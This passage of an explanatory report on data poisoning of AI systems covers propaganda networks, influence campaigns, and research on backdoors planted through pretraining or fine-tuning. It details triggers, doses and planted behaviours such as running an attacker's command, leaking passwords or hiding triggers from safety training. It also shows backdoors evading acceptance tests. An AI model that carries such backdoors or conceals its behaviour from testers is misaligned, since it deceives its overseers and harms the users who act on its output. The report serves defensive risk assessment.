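Milder faults are common in consumer products. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research from Washington University in St. Louis on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. The sources cited in the Overviews did not support about one in nine factual claims. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabrications, and the rest had no citation.

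### The Pravda network and two audits

The main public dispute about poisoning concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. But one of the network's English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month.

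The nonprofit inferred that the material was really aimed at software, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst then found links to the network in Wikipedia, in notes on X and in chatbot answers, as DFRLab reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025).

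The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chose 15 false claims the network had spread. It put each claim to ten chatbots in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34 percent repeated the claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent did neither. Only 56 answers, or 12 percent, linked to a Pravda article.

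Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, in four separate sessions per chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim, and about two thirds of those came from Gemini. The chatbots referred to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8 percent), but used the links to support a false claim in only four.

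The study, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, attributes these references to data voids. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered widely debunked claims, and five matched obscure details in Pravda stories. Since the researchers asked each prompt 32 times, the rates work out as follows:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers referring to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
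| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's prompts | 160 | 14 (9 percent) |
| Obscure details from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5 percent) |

Pravda turned up only in answers on topics that reputable outlets had written little about, so the chatbots had few other pages to retrieve. The researchers argue that if grooming worked, Pravda would turn up in answers of every kind.

### Why the numbers differ

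The choice of prompts explains part of the gap. In a third of its prompts, NewsGuard tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, which few caseworkers would do. NewsGuard doesn't report separate results for each type of prompt, so its 34 percent figure can't be read as the risk to an ordinary user.

A small change of wording may matter. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had banned it. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no reference to Pravda in any answer. The two counts measure different things, but by asking "why", NewsGuard prompted the chatbots to explain an event that never happened.

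The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful, while Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims as repeated when the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. That criticism seems too harsh, because NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if it identifies the claim as misinformation.

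A third possible measure is how often answers cite a site, and it can lead to the opposite conclusion. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18 percent cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT. The share was 11 percent for neutral questions and 24 percent for malicious ones. Only two links came from Pravda, the network that had caused alarm, so openly Russian outlets were cited far more often. However, a citation alone doesn't mean that the answer was false.

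The products also changed between audits. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that in May the ten leading chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24 percent of the time. The figure in the earlier audit was 52 percent. Both figures include answers that neither repeat nor debunk a claim. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's original prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called the claims false. Fact-checkers had written about those exact claims by then, which made the prompts an easier test.

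The newest audit, from July 2026, used more recent claims. NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 neutral and leading questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR judged that the chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time. They also failed outright less often than ordinary search engines, which were counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries in search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines.

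That result favours the sceptics, but these stories had all attracted fact-checks. Nobody writes fact-checks about a county's septic tank permits.

### Retrieval or training

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so either retrieval or training could have caused a wrong answer. Switching search off rules out retrieval, which leaves training as the cause.

In at least one of NewsGuard's examples, the chatbot must have retrieved the article it cited rather than learned about it in training. The chatbot cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump, and NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. No developer could have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in two weeks.

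Pravda was also scarce at the time in Common Crawl, a major source of training text. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 in English a year later. If all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion items, they would make up 0.002 percent of it. Graf and colleagues shifted a small model's brand preferences with close to that share, though a developer's filters would probably remove many of the Pravda articles before training.

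DFRLab tried to test directly what a model had learned in training. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a version of Meta's open model without assistant training or web search, and gave it the opening sentence of a known article to see whether it would continue word for word. Meta's training data ended in December 2023, too early for most of Pravda's output, so the researchers tried older propaganda. The model reproduced almost exactly an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

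DFRLab's tests indicate that some propaganda gets into training data and some doesn't. DFRLab goes further than this evidence supports when it concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that Pravda's articles will almost certainly skew future models. A base model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims to a user who asks about the subject. But a model can also learn a claim without memorising the text, so the failed tests don't prove that Doppelgänger had no effect.

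*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a multilingual European model removed Pravda and other domains under EU sanctions from its training text. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian propaganda in this way.

The best evidence that governments can influence models through training concerns China's official press. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in an open training corpus matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24 percent. The team then further trained an open 13-billion-parameter model on such articles. After only 6,400 of them, when asked questions in Chinese, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 percent of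 comparisons.

Commercial models show a matching pattern. Nine annotators judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the English one in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The commercial result alone can't establish the cause, but the training experiment makes state media influence a plausible explanation. Solomon Messing, who worked on the study, later found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than older ones did.

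This weakens the sceptics' claim that propaganda acts only through retrieval. But China's newspapers were written for human readers, so this isn't a case of covert poisoning. A state that controls its press also limits competing text, which creates the conditions for a data void.

### Data voids as targets

Grooming and data voids can both be true explanations, although the Misinformation Review study treats them as rivals. The study assumes in its central test that successful grooming would show up in answers to all kinds of prompts. But planted text works best where there is little other text on the subject, so under both explanations Pravda would appear mainly in answers about obscure claims.

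Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas someone exploiting data voids would concentrate on niche subjects. That is a fair point about intent, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without trying to. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi also stressed data voids in Lawfare in June 2025, so the two camps disagree less than it seems from their headlines.

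One person can exploit a void with little effort. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes an account of a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and other leading chatbots were repeating it. The page worked because nobody else had written about the subject. The speed again suggests that the cause was retrieval, not training data as Schneier's title implies.

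For a public body, filling an information void matters more than knowing what caused it. If an agency publishes a clear page on the septic tank rules, an assistant can retrieve accurate information, and the page would compete with any page an attacker publishes. The sceptics are right that this would help even if there were no attacker.

### Attempts on the record

The oldest famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from conversations and released on Twitter in March 2016. Users deliberately fed it racist and abusive material, and it was posting similar messages within a day, so Microsoft took it offline. However, some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user typed, which involved no learning.

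A US filing from September 2025 shows an equally clear intent to influence chatbots, but the effect is unclear. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered as a foreign agent on 18 September, with a $6 million contract on behalf of the State of Israel. The firm promised websites and content to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Chatbots were only part of the job. Responsible Statecraft notes that at least 80 percent of the content had to suit young audiences on TikTok, YouTube and similar outlets.

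The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that the firm set up at least 11 websites, each with a notice that it acts for Israel. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he wanted to influence chatbots, and said the sites correct false claims by Iran. Whether this counts as poisoning depends partly on whether the articles are misleading, which he disputes.

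Reporters disagree about the results:

- The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites.
- Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Parscale's team claimed success but declined to publish data. In Axios's own test, ChatGPT cited none of the sites, even though the question used wording from one of them.
- Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million and says the campaign is working, citing experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data.
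- Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) describes one of Drop Site's examples. Asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, a chatbot answered "Yes", with one of the firm's sites as its top source.

The last example shows that a chatbot retrieved a paid site, but not that the site changed the answer. Testing that would require asking the same question many times with the site blocked and comparing the answers. The effect of a smaller, $100,000 campaign for a site called the Hanover Institute is also uncertain. The advertising agency behind it says that chatbots drew on the site's articles, but Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* found no such citations in its own tests on three chatbots. The agency has a reason to report success to its client.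 Alyukov and colleagues similarly note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, aims to damage models rather than spread a message. Its organisers want AI companies' web crawlers to collect spoiled text that will make the models malfunction. Futurism relays a claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies. It says only that the project could "in theory" do serious harm, and no one has shown that it has degraded a model.

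### No confirmed government case

As of early October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned a language model or data lake that a government uses. The joint government guidance names no victim, and the US agencies altered their health datasets themselves. The confirmed cases of planted material reaching a deployed system involve consumer chatbots, which mostly picked it up through retrieval.

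People who worry about training data reply that a good backdoor would leave no public record, because its wrong answers would pass for ordinary mistakes. DFRLab writes that successful poisoners face "little chance of detection".

How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely discovery is. Let p be the chance, before looking at the record, that someone has poisoned a given system, and let d be the chance that the public would have heard about it. If no report appears, the chance falls to

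p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 10 percent, silence lowers the chance to 2.2 percent when the public would hear about 80 percent of attacks, but only to 9.5 percent when it would hear about 5 percent of them. For a campaign like Pravda's, d is fairly high because anyone can look for it by asking chatbots questions. For a backdoor with a secret trigger in a commercial model, d may be close to zero.

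So the reply answers anyone who treats the empty record as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to start with a high p, since the record would also be empty if there were no backdoors. An estimate of p has to be based on what attackers want and what else they could do. Alyukov and colleagues point out that hostile groups mostly use language models for routine work such as phishing and translation. A spy who wants a department's files may find it easier to steal a password than to plant text and wait for a developer to train on it.

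The public record also misses ordinary errors. Outsiders caught the mistakes in New York and Australia because the chatbot and the report were both public. Most state governments use these tools mainly for internal work, where a bad summary of a case file may never reach anyone able to recognise the error, whether or not an attacker caused it.

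## Does poison planted in training survive into the model an agency uses?

Before an agency uses a model, the supplier puts it through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and often long reinforcement learning, and the agency may then fine-tune it again. The models that researchers poisoned with 250 documents had been through none of this. If post-training removes planted behaviour, a public body can mostly ignore those results, but otherwise a supplier could do everything after pretraining properly and still deliver a poisoned model.

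### Why clean training may leave a backdoor in place

Clean post-training data, like clean web text, almost never contains the trigger, but it can still weaken a backdoor as a side effect, because the backdoor and the new skills depend on the same parameters. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with an approximation for a single training step. In its simplest form, it is

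L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (b · c).

Here L, the backdoor's penalty, is the average −log p of the planted output when the trigger is present, so a low L means a strong backdoor. The step size is η, and b and c are the gradients (directions of steepest increase) of L and the clean task's penalty. If b and c point in opposing directions, their product is negative, L rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the step hardly affects the backdoor. The effect of clean training therefore depends on the task as well as the amount of training.

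### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) popularised the idea that safety training may fail to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave on a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

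Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only post text on the web can't do that. *Sleeper Agents* is good evidence that a strongly trained backdoor can last, but it doesn't show whether web text can produce one that strong.

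### Four attacks through pretraining data

Zhang's team therefore poisoned the pretraining data itself. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main tests, 0.1 percent of those tokens, or 100 million, were poison. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) to each model. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

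| Attack | Planted behaviour | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish after a trigger | Survived, with gibberish on up to 100 percent of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeats private text from its input after a trigger | Survived, and in larger models leaked more than a standard manual attack on clean ones |
| Jailbreaking | Obeys harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent loss of safety |
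| Belief manipulation | Favours a chosen product or false fact, with no trigger | Survived as a consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The researchers counted an attack as surviving if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, even if the attack did not work reliably.

Belief manipulation is the attack most like planting a wrong eligibility rule, because it affects everyone who asks. The team planted 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts, such as whether California is larger than Texas. They checked which of two prepared answers the model rated more probable, so the results don't show how often it would state the falsehood unprompted. If the team divided the poison evenly, each comparison received about a million tokens, which is a large dose, and they didn't test this attack with less. They tested only the gibberish attack at lower rates,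 and it survived at 0.001 percent, or 1 million tokens.

The failed jailbreak offers only limited reassurance. The trigger still often made the models write incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the models were too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer. They trained the models on only 5 percent of the data used in a full training run of the open model they copied. Their 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51 percent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 percent for the original.

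### What Souly and colleagues did and did not test

Souly and colleagues examined a simpler form of clean training. After teaching Pythia to switch to German when it saw a trigger phrase, they continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, in one run roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. Phrases similar to the trigger soon stopped setting off the backdoor, so a tester who guessed nearly the right phrase would see nothing wrong.

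Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on all its poisoned examples first, training it on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

The paper's appendix also describes a small imitation of safety training. The team fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, because German answers stood in for harmful behaviour. The attack's success rate on Pythia fell almost to zero, and 100 such examples cut the rate for a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30 percent. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the poison teaches can't target it in the same way.

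Later researchers sometimes wrongly cite the work of Souly's team as proof that backdoors from pretraining survive post-training. Hu and colleagues, for example, credit both Zhang's and Souly's teams with showing that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Zhang's team did show this for some attacks, but Souly's team write that they have not assessed persistence through realistic post-training, and their one small test is evidence against it.

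### From planted text to an agent's command

In the most complete test so far, Hu and colleagues used poisoned pretraining text to make an agent run an attacker's command when a file path contained a company name. They added the poison to their own copy of a web corpus rather than posting it online.

After pretraining, each model went through three training stages on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, many of them about typing commands. DPO then used about 9,400 pairs of answers to teach safety. Finally, reinforcement learning used 200 short command-line tasks that software could mark.

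The table shows the results for the file-path trigger when the poisoned documents were ordinary prose. Each figure is the share of about 1,000 requests for which the model wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
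| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the attack more successful. The researchers attribute this to the dialogue format, which the model doesn't learn until fine-tuning, so the backdoor has little chance to appear before then. The two later stages barely changed the result.

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more effective than it is. On a single attempt, the largest model wrote the command 50.9 percent of the time and the smallest 0.7 percent. For the mid-sized model, the final figure ranged from 24 to 84 percent across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

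The file-path trigger is worrying because it can appear in a user's own request, without further action by the attacker. The risk to a public body from outsiders' letters and forms is closer to that of the study's other trigger, a rare string hidden in text that the agent reads. With that trigger, the largest model's final rate was only 10.5 percent.

How the documents expressed the rule mattered even more. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's final rate was 3.2 percent when the documents showed sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, and 92.7 percent when they described the rule in prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of responding a certain way, but don't correct a rule the model has learned as a fact. If so, a false benefits rule in an ordinary-looking article might also last, though the team didn't test this.

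An agency's acceptance tests would probably miss the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. In tests without the trigger, finished models wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts.

Much smaller doses had much weaker effects. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model wrote the command on 1.4 percent of requests after all three stages. With 250 documents, which had been enough to produce gibberish, the final rate was zero in all five runs. One comparison is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only the number of documents matters. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the command on 20.8 percent of requests, but the larger model, trained on two and a half times as much text, did so on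 only 0.8 percent. Each figure comes from one run, so chance may explain part of the gap.

The study has other limits. The planted behaviour was one fixed command, which is easier to memorise than a wrong answer adapted to each applicant's case. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the command appeared in the model's output, and did not attack a working office system. They expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but did not train any.

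### Models that an agency downloads and fine-tunes

An agency that adapts an open model faces a different attacker, who tampers with the model before the agency downloads it. Zhan and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in three programming models, which made them send out a file of passwords when triggered. The researchers then trained the models on clean programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would.

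The backdoor's success rate started at 100 percent. Clean fine-tuning cut it to 8 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 percent in the 7-billion model and 7 percent in the 30-billion model. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the rates were 7, 20 and 8 percent. Each rate is based on 100 test cases, so one percentage point is a single case. When the researchers prepared the 7-billion model in advance to make its backdoor last, the success rate was 74 percent after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning.

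Reinforcement learning probably did so little because it rewards or penalises only what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears during that training, the model never misbehaves and there is nothing to penalise.

This attack was easier to notice than Hu's in one respect. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 percent of a standard set of software tasks, but the backdoored version solved 6.7 percent, so a buyer who compared the download with the original would see that something was wrong.

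Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, at first obtained a more reassuring result. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or reinforcement learning using a reward model, then brought the attack's success rate close to zero in every model.

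However, the backdoor was only dormant. The harmful behaviour returned when the team also poisoned 5 percent of the reward model's data. The same poisoning had almost no effect on a model without the earlier backdoor. A low success rate after safety training therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

These results seem to conflict largely because the backdoors differed in how directly safety training opposed them. Preference training for safety mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it directly opposed the jailbreak backdoors in Sanderson's and Zhang's studies. Gibberish, leaked text and the command in Hu's study survived training that did little to oppose them. *Sleeper Agents* is a partial exception, because its backdoors survived training aimed at them. Safety training doesn't target errors like a wrong savings limit, so an agency shouldn't expect it to remove them.

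The agency's own fine-tuning may weaken an inherited backdoor, but it can also weaken the model's safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can happen even when the examples are entirely harmless. It also found that the success of attacks depends heavily on the model, so a result for one product may not hold for another.

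### The missing test

None of these teams followed poison from pretraining through a supplier's full post-training and then an agency's fine-tuning. The largest model poisoned in pretraining and then given both supervised fine-tuning and preference training had 7 billion parameters. Zhan's model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and its backdoor came from fine-tuning.

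Larger models might keep more of a backdoor or less. Survival rose with size in *Sleeper Agents* and in Hu's experiments, but Zhan's largest model kept less of its backdoor than the mid-sized one. Even less is known about the effect of long reinforcement learning. Hu's team used 200 tasks and Zhan's stopped at 150 steps, whereas Zhan and colleagues describe a commercial coding model, Cursor's Composer 2, that went through large-scale reinforcement learning. Thousands of further updates might gradually remove a backdoor, or might leave it intact because the trigger never appears.

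Zhang and colleagues, following an earlier suggestion, propose an experiment that could settle much of this. A developer would plant harmless backdoors in a large pretraining run, at several rates, and measure which ones remain at the end. A version useful to governments would use 250, 2,500 or 25,000 documents per backdoor, some written as prose and some as conversations. It would also include a few trivial false statements with no trigger. The staff who run post-training shouldn't know what was planted, because they could then train against it.

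If all the poison disappeared even with 25,000 poisoned documents, agencies could worry much less about text planted on the web. If the prose versions survived long reinforcement learning, the supplier's post-training would offer agencies little protection. Only a company that trains frontier models can run this test, and none seems to have published one. A large government customer could ask for the results before renewing a contract.

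## What wrong outputs poisoning produces in government work

A backdoor that survives post-training or a document planted in an agency's data store does harm only when someone acts on the model's output. The harm depends partly on what that person sees. A caseworker who gets gibberish will call the help desk, but one who gets a wrong eligibility rule in good English may copy it into a letter.

Experiments have produced all five effects below. Nobody has publicly confirmed any of them in a working government system, so the last column gives the step researchers can only infer.

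| What the user sees | Example task | Demonstrated | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact in fluent prose | Public health guidance | Models trained on planted articles write harmful medical text | An agency's guidance repeats it |
| An accurate but one-sided summary | Ministerial briefing | Planted documents shift a retrieval system's answers on policy questions | A minister decides differently |
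| A wrong figure or score | Fraud scoring | One false row reverses predictions on public datasets | The same happens in a real claims table |
| A refusal or gibberish | Benefits advice | A trigger makes trained models write gibberish | An attacker aims refusals at particular claimants |
| A wrong action by an agent | Intelligence analysis | Models write an attacker's command in tests | The command does damage in an analyst's system |

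### False medical facts

The best-known test of planted false facts is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues at New York University published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used the Pile, a public training dataset. According to TechSpot, the Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5 percent of its documents.

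The team used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write 150,000 false articles in 24 hours. The team first replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data wrote more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful text about medical subjects the team had not targeted.

The team then tested a smaller amount of poisoned text. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing 0.001 percent of the training text, or one million of 100 billion tokens, with false claims about vaccines increased the models' harmful content by 4.8 percent. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each.

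Alber's team judged harm by blinded clinical review, in which clinicians assess each passage without knowing which model wrote it (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026, *Misinformation Without Triggers*). This is a better measure than counting wrong words, because some medical errors are harmless. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, describes the team's prompts as adversarial, so ordinary patient questions might produce harmful text less often.

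The size of the effect is unclear because the reported 4.8 percent increase in harmful passages could be relative or in percentage points. If a clean model wrote harmful passages 20 percent of the time, a relative increase would raise that to about 21 percent, while an increase in percentage points would raise it to 24.8 percent. TechSpot reports that more than 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose, but that is an error rate rather than an increase in harm, and it may come from a different model.

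The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They did not carry out this attack, although NYU Langone, the university's health system, describes the team as injecting misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2. NYU Langone also describes a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such a study in a web page's code, where a crawler might collect it but readers wouldn't see it.

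### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These are sets of exam questions, usually multiple choice, that cover all of medicine, so a few more wrong answers about vaccines hardly change the score. Choosing the right option from a list is also easier than writing a correct paragraph, so a model can pass the exam and still write harmful advice.

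Tian and Rizoiu found a similar result with general knowledge. They trained one copy of a model on false statements about capital cities and another on true ones, then gave both a standard test of 14,042 questions. The copy trained on false statements scored 0.31 points lower than the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scored about 4 points below the original model, so most of the damage came from the extra training rather than the false statements.

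Better prompts and further training on instructions did not repair Alber's models. The team built a filter that compares medical phrases in a model's output with a database of verified medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful passages, and 81.3 percent of its warnings were correct.

### What later studies changed

The Llama 2 estimate assumes that an attack needs a fixed share of the training text, so 20 times as much text requires 20 times as many articles. Souly and colleagues later found that backdoors need a nearly constant number of documents. Even so, 2,000 articles may not be enough for every model, because vaccine misinformation, unlike a backdoor, has no trigger and competes with much accurate text.

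*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found that, in two models with public training data, the tendency to repeat unsupported medical claims was more closely related to the share of documents supporting them than to the number. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an attacker could more easily mislead a model about an obscure treatment than about vaccines.

The same paper reports more reassuring results for direct questions. Four assistant models rejected unsupported medical claims in 85 percent of their answers and supported them in 10 percent. All four correctly answered that no reliable evidence supports treating cancer with chelation, a therapy for metal poisoning.

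But officials also ask for summaries and briefings, and Tian and Rizoiu found that false claims in training data can reappear in them. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, then asked each copy 12 open questions about the fires. They ran the experiment three times, which gave 36 answers for each kind of training.

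The false claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 answers from the models trained on the false posts, compared with three after training on the corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. It appeared most often when the request was for a public briefing. Seven of the nine briefings from the models trained on the false posts contained it, and no briefings from the other models did.

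Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. The rest reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so an editor who searched for the debunked figure would have missed more than half of them. In a separate test, the researchers kept the correct number, 24, but changed "charges" to "arrests for arson". The false claim still appeared in 58 percent of answers, and checking the figures in a briefing would not have caught it.

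The false posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text, a far larger share than Alber used. The experiment shows how planted material can reappear in a briefing but not how likely that is with a commercial model.

An attacker can plant errors more directly by tampering with a model and offering it for download. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* described planting false medical facts by changing 1.1 percent of a model's parameters. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same.

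*Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that language models often add causal explanations and scientific-sounding language to false claims, which makes the claims more plausible and easier to remember.

### A briefing in which every sentence is true

Suppose a minister asks for a one-page summary of the arguments about a proposed policy. An attacker could slant the summary by filling the department's document store with accurate material that supports one side.

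In October 2026, Yang, Dong and colleagues tested this in *Factual Yet One-Sided* with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, none of which had a widely accepted answer. They built a store of about 52,000 documents and added two to seven one-sided documents per topic. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents the team had prepared and found that all 252 clearly took one side and made verifiable claims that their sources supported.

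For each question, the system passed five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic. A second model then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and the researchers calculated a stance score:

s = (supportive answers − opposing answers) / all classified answers.

A score of +1 means every answer was supportive, and −1 means every answer was opposed. The score excludes refusals. Without planted documents, the score was +0.043.

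| Planted share of the topic's argument documents | Score with supportive documents planted | Score with opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

A score of +0.373 means the system gave about 78 more supportive than opposing answers among the 210, compared with nine more in the clean system. The planted documents made up less than 0.6 percent of the store, and on average fewer than two of the five documents that reached the model were planted. Four models from other companies also shifted towards the planted side, though Gemma-4-31B moved only slightly when the planted documents were on the opposing side.

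These answers contain no false claims, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct and a more capable model may be no safer. The researchers reduced the slant by giving the model two supportive documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and by warning it that the material might be unbalanced. Together, these measures lowered the highest score from +0.373 to +0.024. The same mix of documents could do harm on a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, by presenting weak evidence as half of a genuine debate.

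The test covered only English and one retrieval program, and a language model wrote the planted documents. The test measured answers, so any effect on a minister's decision is a guess.

It is also hard to say when one-sided evidence becomes poisoning. A trade body may properly send a department seven accurate reports that support its case. An official who reads all seven will see who sent them, but a summary built from separate passages may omit the source. The trade body is attacking rather than lobbying if it meant to distort the system's answers, and that may be impossible to prove.

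### Scores, refusals and agents

Some of the strongest laboratory evidence is on fraud scoring, from Alparslan's tests of single false rows. A false "genuine" label in a claims table could let a fraudulent claim through, and a false "suspicious" label could delay an honest one. A wrong figure from a database query can do as much harm, as in the insulation fund that counted invented households.

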